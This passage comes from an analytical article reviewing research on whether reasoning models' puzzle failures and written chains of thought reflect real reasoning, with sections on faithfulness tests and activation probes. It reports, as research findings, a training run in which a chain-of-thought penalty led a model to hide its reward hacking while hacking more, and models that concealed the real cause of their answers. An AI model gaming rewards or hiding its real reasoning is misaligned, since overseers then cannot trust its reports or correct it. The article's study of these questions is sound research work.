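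But the models usually wrote the list of moves only once, and Lawsen corrected the calculation. At about 10 tokens per move, the solution for eight disks takes 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the limit. Twelve disks take about 41,000 tokens, and 13 take about 82,000, which exceeds the limit. Output limits therefore can't explain the failures with eight disks, but they do rule out a full answer for 13 or more, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped those sizes from the revised paper.

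Lawsen's revised explanation was that the models chose to stop early. In someone else's replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early may explain some failures on very large puzzles, but it doesn't explain an illegal move around move 45.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested whether output limits explain the failures. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and started each new request from the position it had reached. In ten trials at each size, it still failed consistently from about eight disks up. The researchers conclude that output limits were not the whole cause and that the model also had trouble with the puzzle itself. The first conclusion is sound, but the second needs more evidence. Splitting up the answer doesn't reduce the number of moves the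 model has to get right, so a small, constant error rate would produce much the same failures.

In a second version of this test, two copies of the model took turns. They did worse, and began to struggle at only four disks. In most trials they made no illegal moves but went back and forth between positions without reaching the goal, so an accumulation of illegal moves can't explain those failures.

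Lawsen meant the comment as a joke, and The Decoder reports that he described it as filled with errors. Kellogg (2025), in *Claude's rebuttal to Apple's recent paper went viral*, quotes him as saying that he intended "obvious satire" and realised he had "messed up" when people couldn't tell it from real research. Shin's journal club had taken it for a genuine paper by Anthropic researchers and later published a correction. Marcus writes in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* that the episode left Apple's findings looking "basically correct". But the comment's origin as a joke doesn't affect the parts that others can check, and one of its objections led Apple to remove results from the paper.

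### Crossings that nobody could make

That objection concerned River Crossing, which has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. The original paper included such cases and counted every answer to them as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues now report only the cases with fewer than six pairs. They add that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, though the three-pair puzzle takes just 11 crossings.

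The accumulation of small errors is a poor explanation for failure on such a short puzzle. A model would have to get just 76% of its moves right to succeed only 5% of the time over 11 moves. Claude's chain of thought for two pairs, which need only five crossings, suggests a more basic difficulty with the rule. Claude rejected a legal opening, in which the first actor and agent cross and the agent returns, but later used the same opening. It then made an illegal move, sending the second actor and agent to the bank where the first actor was waiting alone, and concluded that its solution was correct.

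Dellibarda Varela and colleagues got much better results with Gemini 2.5 Pro on puzzles that have a solution. It reliably solved cases with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four. These cases are easier than their size suggests, because a boat for four allows a simple routine in which two pairs cross and one pair returns. Every actor stays with their own agent, so the safety rule is never broken, and the routine moves 100 pairs in 197 crossings. Still, the model could repeat a simple pattern about 200 times without a mistake, so length alone did not make it fail.

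Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of crossings work. It had little trouble with a boat for two, the size in the three-pair puzzles that the models Apple tested had failed. Apple did not test Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the results may differ simply because the models do.

The number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty across puzzles. Claude could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, but typically went wrong around the fourth crossing in River Crossing with three pairs. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had less practice with larger River Crossing puzzles because the web contains few examples of them. That would be evidence that the models depend on familiar examples. Lawsen offers another explanation, that some puzzles leave more choices at each step. In the Tower of Hanoi, a solver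 who knows the procedure never has to search for the next move.

### Why didn't the algorithm help?

Shojaee and colleagues expected that following an algorithm would be much easier than finding one. They added the recursive Hanoi solution to the prompt in pseudocode, a simplified form of program, but the models still failed at about the same puzzle sizes. One possible reason is that the models had already learned this famous algorithm but had trouble carrying it out, so supplying it again did not help.

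To answer this, the researchers repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, which has a less familiar solution, and again saw no meaningful improvement. But the algorithm they supplied for that puzzle is a search procedure, not a list of the solution's steps. The model still has to try every legal move, continue from each result and backtrack from dead ends, which may take far more steps than the solution itself. The experiment therefore can't show that the models failed when they only had to follow instructions.

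The Hanoi result is the more informative of the two because that algorithm does determine every move. But as Shin notes, the prompt told the models that they "can" use the algorithm and did not require them to. An evaluator could check the chain of thought to see whether a model tried to follow the algorithm and where it deviated.

Models can also write the algorithm as a program. Lawsen asked several of them, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy from a small number of trials. Lawrence Chan of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made a similar point on LessWrong. The Decoder quotes his view that a language model with a simple code interpreter can do the general reasoning Apple was looking for. Shojaee and colleagues reply that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training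 data. They compare their test to an exam in which students must integrate by hand even though software could do it.

Both sides have a point, because the two tests measure different abilities. Writing the program shows a model can produce a correct general method, though it may have memorized the code for a textbook puzzle. Listing 255 moves shows whether it can carry out the method reliably without help. A program for an unfamiliar puzzle would be better evidence that the model can work out a method for itself.

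### Shorter reasoning on harder puzzles

Shojaee and colleagues interpret the shrinking chain of thought as evidence of a fundamental limit on how models use extra computation. Chan thinks it may show good judgement, since a model that recognises an impractical task has little reason to list thousands of error-prone moves. The shrinkage was strongest in o3-mini, whose full chain of thought OpenAI does not release, and weaker in Claude.

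Token counts don't show why a model wrote less. It may have given up, moved on to summarising the pattern, or mistakenly settled on an early answer. Shin criticises the paper for not examining what the models wrote when this happened, and notes that token counts varied widely between attempts. If models stopped when they could have continued, part of the collapse is a failure to elicit what they could do, and a prompt requiring the full list of moves might have improved their scores. It would not have prevented the illegal moves that came early in the list.

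### What would a newer model's success show?

The models in Apple's study are now obsolete. OpenAI's Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the results were wrong and came from a quirk in how developers had trained those models. He said that GPT-5.5 and later OpenAI models don't have the problem. The article gives no scores to support this, and Bubeck suggested that revisiting the experiments would be interesting. Newer systems have sustained much longer arguments in their proofs of open mathematical problems, though often with software to catch mistakes.

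Kambhampati thinks Apple found the models' "inference horizon", which is how far their training lets them follow a series of steps. He accepts that newer models have extended it, though unevenly, but doubts that they have usually learned the algorithm itself.

A higher score on the same puzzle would not show which of these views is right. At 99% accuracy per move, a model has at least an even chance of solving the puzzle with up to six disks. That limit rises to nine disks at 99.9% accuracy and 12 at 99.99%. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore adds about three disks, whether the model has learned an exact algorithm or only a better approximation of one.

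The error rate per move would be more informative than the size at which a model fails. An evaluator could start a model from many positions in puzzles of different sizes, ask for the next move, and compare the error rates. If the rate stayed about the same as the puzzles grew, the model would probably be using a general procedure with occasional mistakes. If the rate rose sharply beyond familiar sizes, as Claude's seems to have done between seven and eight disks, the procedure would depend on the size of the puzzle, even if the model still solved most of the test puzzles.

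## Does the written reasoning affect the answer?

Several of the findings so far come from reading a model's chain of thought. For example, when graders found steps from the original puzzles in Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions to altered ones, they took this as a sign that memory had misled the model. That inference assumes the text is related to how the model reached its answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if the model relied on the steps it wrote. They test this by changing the text and checking whether the answer changes.

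Testing whether the written reasoning affects the answer works best when researchers can see and edit the whole text. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their reasoning models' raw chains of thought, as Quanta Magazine notes, so most of the evidence comes from smaller, open models.

### Cutting the text short

In a truncation test, researchers cut the chain of thought after some step, add a phrase such as "The final result is", and record the model's answer. If the model gives the same answer after half the chain as after the full chain, it did not need the second half to reach that answer.

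In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) measured, after each reasoning step, how likely several families of reasoning models were to give their eventual final answer. The models usually switched sharply from passing guesses to one stable, confident answer, often in a single step and well before the end. Stopping the reasoning there shortened it by up to 55% with negligible loss of accuracy. Scalena and colleagues call the later steps epiphenomenal, meaning that they accompany the answer without affecting it. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* estimated from models' activations when they had settled on an answer, and found that the estimates matched the written text on only 61.9% of steps.

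The sharp switch is also evidence that the earlier text matters, because the models did not start out with a settled answer. The later text left the answer unchanged, but the models may still have been checking it, just as someone who adds up a bill twice and gets the same total has checked it. To find out whether a model is checking, researchers have to give it an error to catch.

### Deleting a sentence

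Researchers can also delete one step and keep the rest. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, did this with 16 models and six kinds of question, including film reviews, school mathematics and medical exams. They asked each model to think step by step, then split its response into sentences and deleted one at a time. After each deletion, the model answered the question again using the remaining sentences.

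"Necessity" is the share of sentences whose deletion changed the answer. "Sufficiency" is the share that still led to the answer when the model was given only that sentence and the question. The table shows some of the results in per cent. For the reviews, the model only had to decide whether each was positive or negative.

| Model | Necessity, reviews | Sufficiency, reviews | Necessity, mathematics | Sufficiency, mathematics |
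|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 98.2 | 8.8 | 80.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8 | 91.4 | 4.8 | 88.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8 | 96.7 | 3.6 | 93.4 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 | 39.8 | 44.3 | 91.3 | 5.7 |
| o4-mini | 88.3 | 1.6 | 87.5 | 1.7 |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most leading models' written reasoning is decorative, and that the steps affect the answer mainly in models trained to reason with reinforcement learning. The evidence for the second conclusion is weak because they count the distilled Qwen model as trained with reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek made it by fine-tuning on text generated by R1.

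The o4-mini figures are hard to believe. Given a review and one sentence of reasoning, the model supposedly chose the right one of two answers only 1.6% of the time, when guessing would be right about 50% of the time. More likely, the scoring program failed to parse many of the replies. It had already made a similar mistake on news topics, where it first gave Claude Opus a necessity of 73%, later corrected to 3.5%. OpenAI also hides o4-mini's chain of thought, so the deleted sentences came from its visible response, and the model could do new hidden reasoning each time.

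The low figures are more believable, but some of them show very little. For example, GPT-5.4 wrote five sentences about a review that read "very, very slow". Deleting any of them did not change its answer, because the review was still in its input.

### Easy questions and hard ones

Asking a model for the answer alone is a simple way to test whether it needs written reasoning. On the film reviews, DeepSeek-V3.2 was about as accurate without written steps as with them. On school mathematics, writing out the steps raised its accuracy by 55 percentage points, but deleting a single sentence changed its answer less than 4% of the time.

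Basu and Chakraborty call this scaffolding and infer that the specific steps are arbitrary. But a model can often rebuild a deleted step. Suppose it has to subtract 31, 8 and 9 toys from 62, and writes "31 + 8 + 9 = 48. 62 − 48 = 14." If the first sentence is deleted, the second still contains the 48, and if the second is deleted, the model only has to do one easy subtraction. Both sentences may have helped the model find the answer, even though deleting either one doesn't change it.

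Their most extreme example of scaffolding is Kimi-K2.5, whose accuracy on the mathematics problems rose by 94 points when it wrote out steps. That figure is less reliable because Kimi also got only 0–3% of the film reviews right without steps, which again suggests that the program could not read its replies.

Basu and Chakraborty made a better comparison with 400 short examples they wrote themselves. When a review contained one clear signal, deleting a sentence of the reasoning changed DeepSeek-V3.2's answer 8% of the time and Claude Opus's 3%. When the review contained conflicting signals, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story, the figures rose to 28% and 35%. The same models therefore depended more on individual sentences of reasoning when they had to weigh conflicting signals.

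### Two routes to one answer

A model can also use a step that is redundant. Suppose it has to find 20% of 50% of 80, and writes out two solutions:

- 50% of 80 is 40, and 20% of 40 is 8.
- 0.2 × 0.5 is 0.1, and 0.1 × 80 is 8.

When a chain of thought solves a problem in two ways, deleting either solution leaves the other, so the answer stays the same. A deletion test would label both decorative, even if the model had worked through both and become more confident because they agreed. Long chains of thought can easily contain such repetition. On MATH-500, R1 averaged 22 steps per problem and a Qwen3 reasoning model averaged 70, according to *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026).

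Basu and Chakraborty try to rule out redundancy with a calculation. If a model has k independent routes to an answer, they argue, deleting one step can disrupt at most 1/k of them, so necessity is at most 1/k. GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% would then imply at least 1,000 routes to a verdict on a film review, which is absurd. But the formula only sets an upper limit on necessity, so low necessity doesn't imply many routes. The example above has two routes and a necessity of zero.

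At Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, designed a measure that can detect redundant steps. For a step s and the text C before it, the score is

½ ( |P(C, s) − P(C, s′)| + |P(C′, s) − P(C′, s′)| ).

P is the probability that the model gives its original final answer when the researchers make it answer right after the step. A prime (′) means that they changed the numbers in that part of the text by 1 to 3. The first difference is large if the model needs the step even when the earlier text is intact. The second is large if the step can lead to the answer when the earlier text is wrong.

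The second line of the percentage example can be scored using invented probabilities. P is 0.98 with both lines intact, 0.96 with only the second altered, 0.90 with only the first altered and 0.10 with both altered. Altering the second line therefore lowers P by 0.02 when the first line is intact and by 0.80 when the first is also altered. The score is the average of these two drops, 0.41. A test that altered only the second line would find only the drop of 0.02.

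Even with this measure, most steps scored low. On AIME problems, the steps of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 averaged about 0.03. Only 6.4% scored above 0.3, and 2.3% above 0.7. Quanta Magazine reports that the study found 30–60% of steps had minimal causal impact, and adds that performance barely suffers when researchers remove half of the steps.

The measure probably misses many steps that matter. A step that is indispensable but works only together with the earlier text can have a first difference of 1 and a second of 0, which gives a score of 0.5. A step that can produce the answer alone but isn't needed also scores at most 0.5. Few steps can therefore pass 0.7, however useful they are. The researchers also force an answer immediately, so a step that prepares for a calculation much later in the chain may hardly change the probability. This may partly explain why later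 steps scored higher on average. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss some causal pathways.

Their best evidence of decoration comes from self-checking. In one solution, the model found that an octagon's side was 10√2 − 10, or about 4.14 inches. It then wrote "Wait", recalculated the same expression to more decimal places and got 4.14 again. These steps scored below 0.005. About 12% of the Qwen model's self-checking steps and 21% of those by Nemotron, another small reasoning model, also scored that low.

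The researchers then altered the numbers before such low-scoring checks but left the checks intact. The models gave wrong answers, although the checks often contained enough information to correct the errors. This is stronger evidence than a deletion, because there was an error to catch and the models did not use the correction. But the researchers gave the models a text that contradicted itself and asked them to answer immediately. If the models had been free to continue, they might have written a new check and found the error.

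### Inserting an error

Researchers can also insert an error into the model's written reasoning and have the model continue from there. If the answer stays the same, it may not depend on that step, or the model may have corrected the error.

Saffarini, in *Decorative Chain-of-Thought*, tested eleven leading models by corrupting their written reasoning: changing the arithmetic, reversing the logic, swapping a fact or deleting a step. In about a fifth of trials, the answer did not change even though the model could repeat the corrupted reasoning on request. The model had therefore taken in the corrupted text, but it could still have rejected the error. Ye, Loffgren and Kotadia (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupted a step and cut everything after it so that the model could not correct the error in later steps. They then measured how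 much the model's confidence fell on tasks covering matching brackets, logical deduction and school arithmetic. According to Basu and Chakraborty, Ye and colleagues found that steps lost their influence about 70–85% of the way through the chain, which fits with models settling on an answer before they stop writing.

In a better test, researchers predict which wrong answer the model should give. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave two small Qwen3 models lists of facts about things with invented names. Each question took two to six lookups, such as finding the rival of Blick's tutor, and the model wrote down the name it found after each lookup. The researchers changed one written name, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. If the model used the changed name for its next lookup, it should reach a different answer, which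 the researchers could work out from the list.

The larger model, with 4 billion weights, gave the predicted answer 88.2% of the time. The answers could not have come from its training, and if the edit had only disrupted the model, it would rarely have given the predicted name. This is good evidence that the model used its written reasoning.

A visible edit may still exaggerate how much a model relies on its own steps. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane therefore also left the text alone and swapped the model's internal activations at the same step for those from a run with the other name. The model then gave the predicted answer 76.9% of the time. The gap between the two methods was largest on the easiest questions, at 20 points. Part of the gap may come from the limits of the swap, which worked only 83% of the time even on the original fact in the prompt.

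The smaller model relied less on its written steps as the questions got longer. Swapping activations gave the predicted answer 68.4% of the time on questions that took two lookups, but 29.7% on those that took six. So models may become less able to use written steps as questions get longer, even though they need them more.

An unnatural edit can also disturb a model in ways unrelated to the missing information. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers deleted single steps, replaced them with filler or paraphrased them. These edits rarely affected whether the rest of the chain was enough to reach the answer, but deletions and filler generally changed the model's activations at later steps more than paraphrases did. If an answer changes after a deletion, researchers should therefore check whether a harmless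 edit of similar size also changes it.

### Filler and wrong traces

One way to test whether the words in a chain of thought matter is to replace them all with filler. In 2024, researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could work in place of a readable chain of thought. Dots don't state any intermediate results, but each one gives the model another round of computation. William Merrill, one of the researchers, told Quanta Magazine that "there's no guarantee the chain of thought has to be meaningful in any sense". The experiment showed that a model can compute without readable steps, but a model that does write readable steps may still use them.

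In 2025, Kambhampati's group replaced the correct traces in a model's training data for a formal planning task with incorrect or irrelevant ones and found that the model did no worse. Even a model trained only on correct traces sometimes wrote an invalid trace and still produced a correct solution.

These results are good evidence that a model can reach a sound solution without a sound trace, and that evaluators can't infer one from the other. They are weaker evidence about models trained on sensible traces, which may come to rely on the steps they learned. A model trained on irrelevant text has to learn some other way to reach the answer. The result also doesn't hold everywhere, since Lippmann and Yang's models learned less from mathematical traces with wrong answers than from correct ones.

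There is also little reason to expect that rewarding correct answers will make the written reasoning faithful. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to write faithful chains of thought.

### Inserting a thought

The experiments above mostly remove or damage reasoning steps. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead added one. They used 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and for each chose an item that almost always appeared, in this case Albert Einstein. They then inserted a sentence into the chain of thought telling the model to leave that item out, and asked the model to explain the resulting list.

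The inserted sentence gave either an extreme reason, hatred of humans, or a plausible one, such as that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name. The researchers then asked why the model had not mentioned him. The table shows, in per cent, how often the model still listed the item and how often it admitted the inserted reason. Without an inserted sentence, all three models listed the item more than 99% of the time.

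| Model | Still listed, extreme reason | Still listed, plausible reason | Admitted, extreme reason | Admitted, plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4 | 43.6 | 5.1 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1 | 7.1 | 17.9 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8 | 13.9 | 1.0 | 14.2 |

The models usually followed the inserted thought, so text in the chain of thought can change an answer. They also treated the thought as their own. When the researchers put a similar hint in the user's prompt, the model wrote that the user wanted to exclude the item, but when they put it in the chain of thought, the model wrote "I should avoid Lincoln".

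But an instruction to leave out Einstein is not much like a step in a calculation. It tells the model what to answer, and these lists have no correct answer that could lead the model to ignore it. The experiment therefore shows that models can follow instructions in their written reasoning, but it provides little evidence about how much they depend on the reasoning they normally write.

When asked to explain its answer, one model said it had left Einstein out because he overshadowed other scientists, although the inserted sentence didn't mention this. Hao and colleagues conclude that the models conceal the real influence. Some of the rates may exaggerate this, because the researchers describe asking the follow-up question in all 30,000 cases, including those where the model had listed the item. R1 listed it in 43.6% of the cases with a plausible reason. If all its admissions came from the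 other 56.4%, it admitted the reason in up to 63% of those cases. With the extreme reason, the same correction gives only 7%, so this problem doesn't explain the low rate there. An evaluator who asks a model to explain an answer afterwards may therefore get a plausible story instead of the cause, even when the cause is written in the chain of thought.

### A penalty that changed the text

Training can also change what a model writes without making the same change in what it does. In October 2026, Google described a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking applied to the chain of thought. Reward hacking means earning the reward through a shortcut the developers didn't intend, such as passing a test without solving the problem. The system that gave the penalty could see the chain of thought, so the model could reduce the penalty by not mentioning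 its shortcuts.

Google reports in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while features of the solutions that it associates with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Cheng (2026) quotes the report in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong.

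If the features track the number of hacks, 100 hacks at the start would correspond to 126 at the end. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. An evaluator who counted hacking-related words would have concluded that the model was cheating much less, when it was probably cheating more.

In a comparable run where the chain of thought was hidden from the system that gave the penalty, the model kept mentioning hacking at about the same rate throughout. The penalty is therefore probably why the model stopped mentioning it in the other run, although this compares only two small runs.

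## Can looking inside the model settle the question?

A model's written reasoning may not match how it reached its answer, so researchers also study what happens inside the model. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token and passes them to the next layer. Activations carry what the model has computed so far, but people can't easily decode them, as Anthropic explains in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

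Suppose a model correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Researchers might be able to read "Texas" from its activations, although the word isn't in the text. If they then replace "Texas" with "California" inside the model and the answer changes to "Sacramento", they have shown that the model uses this information. This still doesn't show that the model reasons, because it might be able to combine facts in this way only for famous American cities. Researchers often show only that they can read something out of a model, then draw conclusions about how it reasons.

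### Probes and control tasks

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a model's activations. They might train it on the activations for thousands of words, each labelled with its part of speech, then test it on new sentences. High accuracy could mean that the model represents grammar, or that the probe itself learned to recognise each word and memorised its usual label.

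Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition, and trained the same kind of probe on these labels. A language model has no reason to represent such a scheme, so the probe has to memorise it. They then calculated

selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels.

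The table gives their results in per cent for ELMo, a 2018 language model. A linear probe only takes a weighted sum of the activations, while a probe with hidden units can learn more complicated rules.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good on the real labels. But the one with 1,000 hidden units learned the nonsense labels almost as well, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo.

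A control is useful only if it tests for the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a chain of thought would lead to a correct answer when the researchers patched them into the model. Activations from early positions in the chain did so more often than those from late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the study's controls therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main results beat this control, so they had picked up something besides position.

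Controls can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that uses a prompt to extract information from a language model. The method scored 74.5% on random labels, only about 20 points less than on real ones. That would make it the least selective method in the study, but the other tests suggested the opposite. The researchers traced the contradiction to the assumption that a random task measures only what the probe can learn by itself. Activations identify words, and random labels assigned to words are easier to learn when the words are easy to identify.

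The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that high selectivity indicates that the activations encode the property. Even then, the model may not use it.

### Reading the answer early

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes to find when a reasoning model settles on its answer. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, mainly tests recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps to answer.

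At each point in the chain of thought, they predicted the model's final answer, right or wrong, in three ways:

- An attention probe combined the activations from all the text so far, giving more weight to the most informative tokens.
- A forced answer came from cutting off the chain and making the model choose, as in the truncation tests described earlier.
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and reported which answer the model had indicated, if any.

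On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, but the monitor became accurate only later. Boppana and colleagues call this gap performative reasoning, because the model keeps writing as if it were still working out an answer that researchers can already read from its activations. On GPQA, all three methods started near chance and improved together.

They measured the contrast by subtracting the slope of the probe's accuracy from the slope of the monitor's. For example, if the monitor's accuracy climbs steadily from 40% to 95% over the whole chain and the probe's from 85% to 95%, the slopes are 0.55 and 0.10, and the difference is 0.45. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. These are differences in slope, so 0.417 does not mean that 41.7% of the reasoning was for show. The gap between the two benchmarks was smaller for GPT-OSS, which had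 differences of 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA.

In one example, R1 had to choose the meaning of "New World Order" from four options. The probe gave option B a probability of more than 90% before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's reading did not change. This looks like theatre, though a student who immediately thought of B and then checked the other options would produce much the same record.

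Another of the paper's examples shows that a probe can be confident in an answer before the model has settled on one. Asked for the output of a line of Python, R1 leaned towards the answer that is correct in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. At step 38, the model considered how Python 3 differs and changed its answer. Someone who had stopped at 90% would have concluded that the rest of the reasoning was unnecessary.

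Boppana and colleagues also checked whether moments of apparent doubt were staged. In the 215 of 522 MMLU responses where the probe stayed at 90% or higher throughout, R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation in 2.0% of steps, compared with 4.5% in the others. Expressions of doubt therefore carry some information about the model's internal state. But the paper's summary goes too far in saying they occur "almost exclusively" alongside large shifts in the probe's reading, since they were still about half as common without such a shift. The timing also varied with the model and the questions, as doubts tended to follow a shift, precede one or show no clear relation to it.

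### A readable answer is not a decision

When a model compares several candidate answers in writing, its activations just before it names one must contain the information needed to produce that name. A probe that seems to detect the model's decision may therefore be detecting the next word it will write. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this by training two probes at the same positions, one to predict the next candidate the model would mention and the other to predict its final answer.

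They used artificial puzzles with several candidate answers and looked at the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, provided it had not yet named the right one. For Qwen3.5-4B, the probes identified the next mention 96.6% of the time and the final answer 22.1% of the time. With K candidates, guessing would be right 1/K of the time for the final answer and 1/(K − 1) of the time for the next mention, which can't be the right candidate. Han and colleagues subtract the average of these rates from each accuracy:

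(0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186) ≈ 0.70.

The probes could therefore read what the model was about to write, but hardly anything about its final answer further ahead. They couldn't read that answer 16 tokens before the model wrote it in its conclusion, but could 86% of the time one token before. Llama 3.1 8B gave a similar result.

A probe can also miss information that is there. Han and colleagues checked for this by adding an artificial signal for the right answer to the activations. The probe detected the signal 97.5% of the time at full strength, and at a tenth of that strength it still did better than it had on the unaltered activations. So the probe could detect signals of that kind, though the model might encode its answer in some other form.

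The result did not hold in a test closer to Boppana and colleagues', in which Han and colleagues trained an attention probe on a Qwen3-8B reasoning model answering MMLU questions. The probe beat the baseline by 63 points when predicting the final answer, but by only 23 when predicting the next option mentioned. It could predict the final answer even before the model had mentioned any option. On questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one only 11.5% of the time, so it wasn't simply solving the questions. The two experiments differ in model, task, position and probe, and an attempt to separate these factors failed because some probes did not train properly.

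This doesn't challenge Boppana and colleagues' measurements, and even supports them for recall questions. But it does undermine the inference that a model has decided on an answer because researchers can read that answer from its activations. To justify that inference, researchers would have to change the supposed decision inside the model and see whether the answer changes. Han and colleagues tried pushing activations in the direction their probe had found, but this changed none of 400 answers even at the point where the model was about to give its answer, so they drew no conclusion. They then replaced the activations at one layer just before the model mentioned a candidate with those from just before it mentioned a different one. This changed which candidate the model mentioned next in 70% of cases, but changed the final answer in only 0.5%. In these puzzles, at least, the candidate a model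 is about to mention seems to have little effect on its final answer.

### Features that respond to "wait"

A probe tests for information that the researcher has specified in advance, but a sparse autoencoder needs no such target. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from thousands of features, with a penalty for using many at once. Researchers then try to interpret each feature from the text that activates it. Several groups have looked for "reasoning features" by picking those that respond more strongly to texts with a chain of thought than to texts without one.

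But the two kinds of text also differ in vocabulary. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, set three criteria for a genuine reasoning feature:

- It responds reliably to text that contains reasoning and much less to other text.
- It does not respond to ordinary text that merely contains phrases typical of reasoning, such as "therefore".
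- It keeps responding when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its logic.

They also explain mathematically why an autoencoder might favour cue words. Let h be the model's activations, W a set of directions, one per feature, and z the strength of each feature. The autoencoder looks for the z that minimises

‖h − Wz‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|.

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activations, and the second is the penalty. Suppose the word "wait" always adds 1 along a single direction. The rest of the reasoning has the same overall size but varies from text to text, so it spreads over 100 directions with about 0.1 in each. If the directions are at right angles and λ = 0.6, the best solution lowers every strength by 0.3 and sets anything smaller than that to zero. This reduces the strength of "wait" to 0.7 and leaves less than 0.3% of the rest, measured by squared size.

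Ma and colleagues offer this simplified case as a reason to run the tests, not as proof. A real autoencoder learns its own directions, and one of them might represent a common pattern of reasoning.

The researchers tested six open models, including Gemma 3 and a Llama model distilled from R1, in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each combination, they picked the 100 features that best separated chains of thought from ordinary web text. They found the tokens that activated each feature most strongly and inserted a few of them, usually two or three words or short phrases, into the web text. If a feature tracked reasoning, these insertions should have had little effect on its activation.

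Between 45% and 90% of the features responded to the inserted tokens, depending on the combination. That range counts weak responses, with average activation rising by as little as a fifth of a standard deviation. Ma and colleagues also tried several ways of inserting the tokens and classified each feature by its strongest response, which makes weak effects more likely to appear by chance. In the 14 combinations reported in the main text, 23% to 66% of features had a large response, of at least 0.8 standard deviations. Cue words therefore explain a substantial share of the supposed reasoning features, but a smaller share than the 45% to 90% range suggests.

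Gemini 3 Pro looked for counterexamples for the features that had not responded. It guessed what a feature detected, wrote ordinary text with that pattern, and paraphrased reasoning that had activated the feature. The researchers counted ordinary text as a counterexample if it produced more than half of the feature's maximum activation, and a paraphrase if it produced less than a twentieth. Gemini had up to ten rounds. None of the 248 features it examined met the criteria for genuine reasoning. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to the formal style of "We are given".

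This test is severe because it uses ten rounds of deliberate search, and many useful features might fail it. The models were also reading 64-token pieces of reasoning written by people or other models, rather than solving problems. A feature that responds to such text may detect a style of writing even if other parts of the model do the reasoning. Ma and colleagues accept that reasoning may be spread over many features or take a form that a single feature can't capture. Their results are strong evidence against labelling a feature "reasoning" just because it responds to chains of thought, but only weak evidence about whether the models reason.

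They also tried amplifying three of the features in Gemma 3 12B. Scores stayed the same or fell, in one case from 37.9% to 13.6% on GPQA. Guessing would give about 25%, so amplifying the feature had probably disrupted the model's ability to give a usable answer, and the drop is weak evidence about what the feature represents.

### One direction for reasoning?

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, made a bolder claim. They took the activations at the end of each question, just before the model answered, and computed

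r = average over reasoning questions − average over memory questions.

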